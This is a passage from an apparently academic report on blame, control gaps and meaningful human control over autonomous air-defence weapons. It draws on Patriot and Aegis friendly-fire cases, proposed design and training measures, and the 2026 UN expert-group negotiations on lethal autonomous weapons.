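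Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that wanting to blame something does not make it a moral agent. An organisation that responds only to its own interests and not to moral reasons is exempt from blame for much the same reason as a young child. They also think Copp is too quick to conclude that no individual is to blame. They distinguish an organisation's operators, who carry out its actions, from its "enablers", who set up the conditions in which operators work, and an enabler may be to blame even if every operator has an excuse. In the example of the vote, whoever introduced the procedure might have noticed that it could lead to the approval of something everyone opposed. The officers could also have pointed this out when they saw the result.

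Armies have lawyers, rules of engagement and courts martial, so they seem able to respond to moral reasons, and there is a reasonable case for blaming them as well as their members. Blaming an army can be valuable after an accident, because the army can compensate a family or withdraw a faulty manual. But it doesn't satisfy the tracing condition, which requires at least one human being who meets both parts. This requirement makes sense because an army can notice a fault and act on it only if particular people do, so we still need to know who they are and how they communicate.

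List proposes that society should let powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if their structures make them fit to be held responsible. He makes a similar proposal for machines, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that knowing who will answer for the harm does not make the harm less likely.

### Oversight before, during and after use

Ilse Verdiesen, working with Santoni de Sio and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, shifts attention from individuals to the whole system of oversight. Their framework divides control into three layers (institutions, people working with the weapon, and the technology itself) and three periods (before, during and after use), making nine boxes. They fill these with instruments that the Dutch armed forces already use for ordinary weapons.

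| | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Institutions** | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | The military's process for choosing targets | Evaluation for parliament |
| **People and weapon** | Rules of engagement and limits on the area of operations | A controller who directs air attacks | Report on each use of a weapon, which goes to the public prosecutor |
| **Technology** | Setting for how freely the weapon may fire | Guidance signals, on weapons that have them | Assessment of the damage |

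The framework is mainly about accountability, which Verdiesen and colleagues define as a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it and pass judgement. They describe three ways accountability can fail. The machine's records may be inaccessible, its users may lack the skill or motivation to interpret what it did, or no institution may make them explain themselves. The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is at least partly a failure of records, if Riggs is right that none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

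Verdiesen and colleagues find two weaknesses in the control of autonomous weapons during use. No independent institution oversees the weapon, and nobody controls the particular actions it takes to reach its goal. They also point out that lessons from Dutch evaluations often don't influence the next mission's mandate, partly because the evaluations are national while the UN or NATO writes the mandate.

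"During use" can mean a deployment of several months as well as an engagement of 20 seconds. An independent body could not reasonably be expected to supervise the engagement, but it could supervise the deployment. The USS Gettysburg had IFF trouble for weeks before it fired on friendly jets, long enough for someone outside the ship to ask why it was still on duty.

A more serious objection is that an armed force could fill in all nine boxes and still issue the shortened manual. The rules of engagement and the report on the helicopter would both exist, but neither would have given the commander the missing sentence. The framework is most useful for identifying the links that the relaxed requirement depends on. It shows where a warning should go next, but someone still has to check that it arrives.

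### Responsibility gaps and control gaps

All these proposals take for granted that divided knowledge can leave a responsibility gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are any such gaps. The two philosophers set out their argument more formally in 2024. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what a machine or organisation did, although no human being can be blamed for it, and then reason as follows:

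1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it to someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it must be possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to attribute it to someone.

If the argument is sound, responsibility gaps as they define them cannot occur. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think people believe in these gaps because they overlook two possibilities. One is that nobody is to blame, because a terrible outcome was an accident or everyone had a good excuse. The other is that someone is indirectly to blame, often a person who was nowhere near the scene. On this view, an inquiry into the helicopter should ask who let an editor cut safety warnings without consulting the programmers. If that person was careless, they may be indirectly to blame for the deaths. If nobody was careless, the deaths were a tragedy for which nobody is to blame.

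They also criticise a comparison often used to argue that gaps exist: a human who had done what the machine did would be to blame. A machine that cannot understand moral reasons is more like a young child than an adult, and harm caused by a young child does not leave blame that must be assigned to someone.

One can accept this argument and still talk about responsibility gaps by defining them differently. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility gaps*, defines them as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories allow us to attribute and how much strong intuitions suggest we should. A mismatch between theory and intuition is not incoherent. This report's definition is similar, since it refers to harms for which it *seems* that someone should be responsible. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes dividing the concept in two. So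 the argument succeeds against one definition of responsibility gaps, but it doesn't show that people who worry about them are confused.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem in these cases is a control gap. They use "moral control" for the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A person, machine or organisation has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. The sign of a control gap is an unacceptable risk to others. A drunk driver has a control gap even if everyone gets home safely, while a careful, sober driver who crashes because the sun was in their eyes does not.

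This describes the battery with the shortened manual well. It had a control gap from the moment IFF began to fail, because it could destroy friendly aircraft and nobody was likely to stop it. An inspector could have found the gap before the helicopter took off, without deciding whom to blame. In their work on AI agents, Baum and colleagues also prefer to speak of closing control gaps.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that there is a duty to close control gaps, and that for machines this duty falls on the enablers. These include designers, manufacturers and regulators, and correspond roughly to this report's upstream agents. They can close a gap by giving the machine or its operators more control, or by making the situation less dangerous so that less control is needed.

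But a duty that falls on so many people can go unmet. The programmers wrote the warning and the commander read the manual, so both did something towards closing the gap, yet it stayed open. Somebody still has to know about the gap and regard closing it as their job, which is very close to what the tracing condition requires. The idea of a control gap better explains what was wrong with the battery, but we still need to say who should have fixed it. The idea also depends on a threshold for acceptable risk, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do not specify, though they say that machines may have to meet a higher standard than people.

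The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich denies the gap for a different reason. The usual argument for it depends on the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. Himmelreich rejects this, at least where the commander has a real choice and harm is a risk only if the weapon is deployed. That is plausible, and it applies to the commander who left the battery in automatic mode. But Himmelreich sets aside the question of what a person must know to be responsible. In cases of divided knowledge, the commander could have switched the weapon off but did not know how important it was to do so.

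### Is responsibility the point of human control?

Some critics think this debate gives responsibility too much weight. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic distinguishes five purposes that human control might serve: safety, responsibility, dignity, democratic consent and public trust in an institution. Each purpose may require people in different places. If the purpose is safety, people belong wherever they reduce errors, and experiments should settle where that is. If it is dignity, many accounts require a human to make the final decision to kill. If it is responsibility, there is more freedom in where to place people, and even an arbitrary assignment might be enough as long as it is clear.

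That last suggestion could work for deciding who pays compensation, but using it to decide whom to blame would let an army turn any operator into a moral crumple zone.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the tracing condition already serves both safety and responsibility, because the person who can fairly be blamed is also the person best placed to prevent the harm. This is often true of commanders. It is less true of an operator who has 20 seconds for a check that takes 30, since that operator adds little safety. Davidovic mentions the defence of ships against missiles as a case where speed may rule out useful human control. If an army keeps the operator in place mainly so that someone can answer for mistakes, it is pursuing responsibility with little gain in safety, and Davidovic is right that we should say which of the two we are pursuing.

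Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend the use of autonomous weapons in war and argue that responsibility is not the crucial moral question. They are responding to the philosopher Robert Sparrow. In Veluwenkamp's summary, Sparrow argues that humanitarian law requires that someone can always justly be held responsible for deaths in war, and that autonomous weapons are impermissible because they would break this rule. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, also discusses this kind of argument and distinguishes it from worries about proliferation or abuse by governments.

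Taken literally, Sparrow's requirement seems too strong. An ordinary artillery shell can have a hidden defect that no reasonable inspection would have found, and if it falls short and kills someone, there may be nobody to blame. Few people would conclude that this makes artillery impermissible. A weaker requirement is that an army should not use a weapon if it can foresee that serious mistakes will keep happening with nobody in a position to prevent them. The critics' arguments mostly don't apply to this version, which is enough for the tracing condition.

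### What follows for blaming the operator

The tracing condition is a test of the whole system, so knowing who satisfies it settles less about the operator than one might expect.

An operator who meets both parts is a candidate for blame, but may still have a good defence. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish a justification, where a more important obligation made the act right, from an excuse, where the act was wrong but the person was not to blame. An operator who knows that some "hostile" labels are wrong may be justified in firing if holding fire would probably let a missile hit a crowded base. Threats or pressure from superiors might provide an excuse. The operator's understanding does not clear the commander, who may have created the emergency by neglecting the radar.

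Suppose that only an upstream agent meets both parts of the tracing condition. The battery's commander has read the full warning and accepts responsibility for using automatic mode, but has not told the operator about the warning. It would be wrong to blame the operator for failing to suspect a label they had every reason to trust. Suppose instead that a different operator, who knows just as little about the software, receives a clear order to hold fire on a track and fires anyway. This operator is to blame, even though the commander still satisfies the tracing condition. The commander's understanding therefore has no bearing on whether the operator is to blame, and an inquiry has to look at what the operator did.

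The commander may not be to blame either. A commander who understood the risk, reduced it as far as possible and had no safer way to protect the base may have done nothing wrong.

If no one meets both parts, that is not a reason to blame the operator, who knows no more just because everyone else is ignorant. People may still be strongly tempted to do so, because the operator is easy to find and acted last, and because they think someone must answer for the deaths and nobody further up qualifies. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that a control gap often explains why operators are blameless, because it puts an obstacle in their way that they cannot remove.

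This excuse covers only what the obstacle prevented an operator from doing. An operator who doesn't understand the classification software can still obey an order to hold fire, keep an honest record and report a fault, which is where the Gettysburg's crew fell short. Suppose an operator notices on three nights that the display is dropping friendly replies but tells nobody. On the fourth night, the operator approves a shot at a friendly jet that the screen shows as hostile, with no time to check. The operator may have an excellent excuse for approving the shot but none for failing to report the fault.

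How serious the operator's silence was depends on what they could have expected a report to achieve. It was a grave failure if officers had acted on similar reports before, but much more understandable if they had ignored the last five. Even then, another report would have taken little effort and might have reached someone new. Van de Poel and Sand argue in *Responsibility beyond Control* that people can also take responsibility for the future beyond what they control. An operator might do this by raising the fault with other units after the battalion has lost interest. That would be admirable, but it would be unfair to blame an operator who reported the fault and stopped there.

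An inquiry should therefore state exactly what a reprimand is for. It may be fair to reprimand this operator for failing to report a known IFF fault on three nights, even if it is not fair to reprimand them for destroying a friendly aircraft.

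## Training, design and rules that could let an operator meet the condition

Fair blame after an accident does little for the next crew unless somebody also changes what operators know and what they may do. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can aim for. Their examples are automated cars and software that screens job applicants, but the properties apply to a missile battery fairly easily:

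1. The system has explicit limits on where it may work, covering what it ought to do as well as what it can do. A battery's limits might say that automatic mode is only for ballistic missiles, over an area with no friendly aircraft.
2. The people and the machine have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits. A crew who think the battery is waiting for their approval when it is in automatic mode lack this.
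3. People have enough ability and authority to act on the responsibility they bear.
4. Explicit links connect what the system does with human decisions. Whoever makes a morally serious decision knows that it is theirs, and an investigator can work back from an outcome to the decisions behind it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think that a system completely lacking any one of these is not under meaningful human control, and that a system with all four might not be either. They accept that the explicit links demand more than the original tracing condition. They report no tests of whether such measures work.

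### Training on how the weapon fails

Training mostly serves the knowledge part of tracing, and it mostly provides general understanding. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, want it to cover a weapon's likely limits as well as the established ones. Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), which combines what governments, campaigners and scholars asked for between 2013 and 2021, is more specific, separating awareness of the weapon, awareness of its surroundings, and awareness of how the two interact. For example, an artillery officer who knows the mortar and the weather can still miss if they don't know how wind affects the shell.

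The crew that shot down the Tornado seem to have lacked awareness of interaction, because they had little idea how a jet without a working transponder would appear in the Patriot system.

This knowledge need not be very technical. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) compares it to the knowledge a driver needs to use a navigation system. The driver needs to know roughly how the system behaves, but not how it calculates a route.

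It is less clear that training works. Hawley doubts that it would solve most of the problem. Two cases are more hopeful. Alpha Battery's officers checked a missile symbol before firing, and the West Point cadets relied less on an adviser whose testing was unfinished. But Alpha's officers had learned about false tracks during live operations, and the cadets differed from the public in more than their training, so neither case tests whether a training course would work.

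A better test would replay recordings of actual false tracks and missiles, and make crews say which is which before the last moment to launch. To collect the recordings, an army would first need batteries with working data recorders. It could then score the crew's answers and repeat the test six months later, when the crew may have become more trusting again.

### Displays that show evidence

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, do not count pressing "fire" without awareness when a computer gives the cue as real control. A screen that offers only a label and a button encourages this. Amoroso and Tamburrini say that operators and commanders should get enough intelligible information to follow what is happening, and that the machine should give its reasons for proposing a target.

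During an engagement lasting seconds, it is probably better to show the operator flight data to compare with the software's label than the reasons for that label. Fogarty's proposal to put altitude on the Navy's large screens is an example. Reasons take time to read, and they come from the same software as the label. A message saying that the Tornado's flight path matched that of an anti-radiation missile would have been true, but it would have made the crew more confident in the wrong label. Reasons are more useful before an engagement, when a crew reviewing the previous day's tracks has time to notice that the criteria are too broad.

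A display of whether IFF is working reveals nothing about a particular aircraft, but it can still change what the operator should do. Take the invented battery again, and suppose there is no time to check any track, so the operator can only approve every "hostile" label or refuse every one. Approving them all stops 9.8 attackers on average. It also destroys 1.9 friendly aircraft if IFF is working and 19 if it has degraded. Let *c* be how bad it is to let one attacker through, compared with destroying one friendly aircraft. Approving every label is the better policy if:

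- 9.8*c* > 1.9, so *c* > 0.19, with IFF working
- 9.8*c* > 19, so *c* > 1.9, with IFF degraded

A commander who thinks the two outcomes equally bad (*c* = 1) should want every label approved on a normal night and every label refused when IFF is down. If the attackers are ballistic missiles aimed at a crowded base, *c* may be well above 1.9, and the operator should fire either way. In the cases between, the operator needs to know the state of the equipment, which is often visible long before any aircraft appears. The sailors on watch in USS Gettysburg did not know that their IFF had failed. A clear warning about IFF is probably the most worthwhile change to a console.

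Displays may also affect the moral-awareness part of the condition. The 2023 Belgian drone experiment gives only a weak reason to prefer displays that show evidence over displays that give a verdict, because the difference in how responsible participants felt was not statistically significant.

### Limits on automatic mode

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single standard of control for all weapons and propose rules of the form "if the weapon has this purpose, in this place, and works in this way, then people must have at least this much control". Each rule sets the required control on a five-level scale adapted from Noel Sharkey. The examples in the table are added here for comparison.

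| Level | Who does what | Example | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | A gunner aiming by eye | By default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses one | An operator picking from a ranked list | By default |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve | Patriot in semi-automatic mode | If states agree an exception, for instance for targets planned in advance |
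| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can override it | Patriot or Phalanx in automatic mode | If states agree an exception, for purely defensive weapons used against objects |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with nobody further involved | A missile that searches an area alone | Almost never |

The default is so strict that even Patriot's semi-automatic mode would need an exception that other countries had accepted. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not want to ban weapons like Phalanx, and the exception for defence against objects covers them. They also accept that supervision at level 4 can become a formality as weapons get faster.

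Patriot fits the exception less well, because it fires at crewed aircraft as well as missiles, and Amoroso and Tamburrini group occupied vehicles with human targets. A rule allowing automatic mode only against missiles would have given the least human control to the tracks that the software misclassified in 2003, because both crews' displays showed missiles. The rule also needs a condition that people can check without relying on the software's classification, such as whether friendly aircraft will be in the zone that hour. The proposal allows for this, since the "where" part of each rule is supposed to give special weight to civilians and friendly forces.

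Clearing friendly aircraft from the zone can prevent more labelling errors than repairing the equipment. Suppose planners route most of these aircraft elsewhere, so that the invented battery follows 10 friendly tracks instead of 190. With IFF degraded, it then mislabels only one of them on average, and about 9% of its "hostile" labels are wrong. In the crowded sky, the figure was 66% with IFF degraded and 16% with it working. The operator knows no more about the weapon than before, but there are fewer friendly aircraft to misidentify, so a general understanding comes much closer to being enough.

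Van Diggelen, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, and colleagues describe five patterns of control. In the two simplest, one person or a team directs the machine in real time. In the next two, people give the machine either exact instructions or a goal beforehand. In the fifth, which the researchers consider not yet feasible, people and machines work as a team. In air defence against hypersonic missiles, for example, they say speed can rule out real-time control and leave only instructions given in advance.

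Instructing a weapon in advance requires what van Diggelen and colleagues call anticipatory awareness, an accurate expectation of the situations the weapon will meet. If something unforeseen happens, people may lose control of the weapon. Van Diggelen and colleagues think Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and attacks them by itself, can still be under human control because it searches for only two hours and is not meant for places as unpredictable as cities. Amoroso and Tamburrini are more worried by the Harpy NG, which can search for nine hours, long enough for the enemy to move a radar next to a school.

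Neither paper gives a number of hours that is too many. A battery left in automatic mode for a whole shift, while friendly aircraft take off and land, is more like the nine-hour search, even though each engagement takes seconds.

### Authority matched to ability

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues borrow a rule from earlier work on human–machine systems, which one can write as:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

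People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to do, and should have authority only over what they are able to do. Being able to act requires enough time, so a car that warns its driver at the last second reduces the driver's ability to steer to safety. This rule supports the moral-awareness part of the tracing condition, since it is rarely fair to blame operators who had no power to change the outcome.

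An army can satisfy the rule by making operators more capable or by giving them less authority, as when Patriot units lost permission to fire in self-defence in 2003. Reducing operators' authority may protect them from unfair blame, but it does not improve anyone's understanding of the weapon.

The rule is also too blunt for a veto. The operator of the invented battery cannot check most tracks in time, so a strict reading would take away the power to stop a shot, even from an operator who has just heard a friendly pilot on the radio. An operator's ability varies from one track to the next, but an army has to fix authority in advance. Operators should therefore keep the veto and be responsible only for what they could have found out, although a mistaken veto can let a missile through.

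In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of the British defence laboratory Dstl use "nominal control" to describe cases where a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy and has too little time, understanding or power to affect the result. They list six dimensions of control: time, freedom of choice, the ability to change what the system does, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. A well-trained operator could do well on most of these and still have no useful control because there is too little time.

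Amoroso and Tamburrini want human controllers to act as "accountability attractors", meaning that the legal conditions for holding someone criminally responsible are always in place. This aim is reasonable if the controllers really have control, but if their control is only nominal, the term fairly describes a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

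### Certification before purchase

Certification can establish how a weapon fails, but testers and buyers learn this first. Boardman and McNeish include legal and ethical review, bias checks and acceptance trials in certification, and want a new assessment whenever an armed force connects one system to others. This reassessment is easy to neglect. The trouble aboard the Gettysburg involved Aegis, IFF and the Link 16 data network, and testing any one of them might not have revealed it.

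An operator cannot rely on certification alone. Van Diggelen and colleagues consider small drones that hunt people by face recognition. They argue that if the operator cannot predict the drone's behaviour, trust in the manufacturer and the certifying agency does not make up for it, because neither the manufacturer nor the agency was close enough to the event to know its circumstances.

Past experience suggests that faults are easier to find than to fix, since the weakness of encrypted IFF was known but still present in Iraq. A certificate would help operators more if it came with a page of known failures written for crews, and if it lapsed whenever the software changed. A designer who had to sign that page would also find it harder to regard the weapon's use as someone else's responsibility.

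Another weakness of national certification is that each country sets its own criteria and can change them. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that senior American officials could override their own department's policy on autonomous weapons, so a weapon that failed a review one year might pass later.

### What official texts require, and of whom

Legal writing on human control focuses mostly on the commander. Kwik's central figure is the "Deployer", the person, usually an officer, who decides whether to use the weapon. The Deployer must also understand the weapon, restrict how it operates, and be able to predict the result. Kwik includes an operator only where a live connection lets someone supervise the weapon, and Kwik's sources disagree about whether the law requires such a connection. Calvert's complaint that Kwik includes no human except the operator is therefore mistaken. The mistake is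 understandable because the operator is the only person in Kwik's diagram.

US Directive 3000.09, the American defence department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that allow "commanders and operators" to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. This requirement appears in both the 2012 and 2023 versions. The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. It therefore demands some understanding from the operator, although the duty falls on the weapon's designer and the directive does not set how many seconds an operator must have.

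The 2012 version had a special provision for time-critical attacks. It allowed a weapon defending a crewed base or ship to select and engage targets by itself, provided that it did not select people as targets and an operator could stop it before it did unacceptable damage. This describes Phalanx quite well. The provision would have done little to protect the F/A-18's pilot, because an operator won't stop an engagement without seeing a reason to.

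The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has tended to place control with the commander. In a 2016 paper that Kwik quotes, it based control on the commander's sufficient knowledge of how the weapon works. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) commented on a draft from the expert group that discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva. It supported a ban on using such weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the laws of war require. It also supported requirements that their operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. These requirements apply to the weapon and don't specify who must be able to follow the explanation. The ICRC wanted any treaty to go further by prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature. That limit would rule out an airliner as a target but not an incoming missile,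 and a crew can apply it only if it knows which of the two is on the screen.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the report sets out elements of a possible agreement and describes the weapons it covers as combinations of weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had required a "functionally integrated" combination.

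Sari thinks the new wording may cover sensors and data links that only have the potential to contribute to an attack, and that these might then need legal review. Reviewing them could be a burden, but the Gettysburg's problems arose in a combination of this kind. The description depends on what a weapon can do, so it seems to include a Patriot even in semi-automatic mode. Whether the description includes a gun that normally destroys only missiles is less certain, because it mentions loss of life.

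The drafts were vague about who has to understand the weapon. In March 2026, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the text called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". In *Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots said the text also referred to a "chain of human command and control". The coalition welcomed a paragraph on improving users' functional understanding of the systems. "Users" could mean operators, commanders or both, and a chain of command includes everyone from the operator upwards. By August the draft had a paragraph on human judgement and control with four specific measures, which the ICRC wanted to keep.

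None of this guarantees equally strong wording in the adopted report. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Governments also disagree about what the report commits them to. In a UN transcript, Turkey's delegation stated for the record that the report's references to control and human judgement do not create new legal standards or require constant direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use.

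The next decision was up to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the group meets. During the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control. The conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that states could not agree to start negotiating a new protocol, and that the experts will keep drafting an instrument until 2028 and are to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), says that most states favour a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia are reluctant.

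The drafters therefore have until 2028 to replace "users" with more exact wording. A useful version would set separate requirements for what the person who chooses the mode must know and what the person at the console must be able to find out in the time available.

### Choosing the mode when there is no time to judge the target

All these measures can still leave an operator without particular understanding of the next track.

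Better design can help an operator meet the condition. If a new display cut the invented battery's 30-second check to 15 seconds, the operator could finish it within the 20 seconds available and would have particular understanding of that track. But if three "hostile" labels appeared at once, the operator would have time to check only one and would have to treat the other two according to some general policy, as before.

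A common reply is that people can control a weapon by choosing whether and how to use it, even if nobody judges each target. Kwik calls the choice of weapon the ultimate form of human control, and quotes van den Boogaard and Roorda's view that an inability to understand a system's possible effects "may be fully compensated by a full capacity to decide on its use".

"Fully" is too strong. People who don't understand a weapon can safely decide not to use it, but using it would be a gamble. The rest of Kwik's framework supports a weaker claim, that awareness has to come first and tighter limits on time, place or targets can make up for gaps in it. For example, people need to know less about the software when the weapon is confined to a smaller and emptier zone.

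This modest version is a good defence of the commander's control, but it helps the operator only if the operator has some say over the mode or the conditions. An army could arrange that. Suppose the invented battery's commander decides beforehand, perhaps in an advance directive of the kind Devitt proposes, that the battery must leave automatic mode whenever IFF degrades. The console gives a clear warning, and the operator is trained to understand it and authorised to change the mode without asking. The operator then has minutes to decide, knows enough to do so, and can see that others could fairly blame them for ignoring the warning. For that decision, the operator meets both parts of the tracing condition, even though they could not meet a version that required particular understanding of every track.

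One difficulty is that leaving automatic mode during a ballistic missile attack might leave the base undefended, so the directive would have to specify when to stay in automatic mode and accept the risk to friendly aircraft. The commander would make that choice, and the operator should not have to answer for it. The other difficulty is that a warning about the battery's own equipment would not reveal a fault in an aircraft. The Tornado's transponder had failed, so the jet would have sent no reply even if the Patriot console had shown that its own IFF was working.
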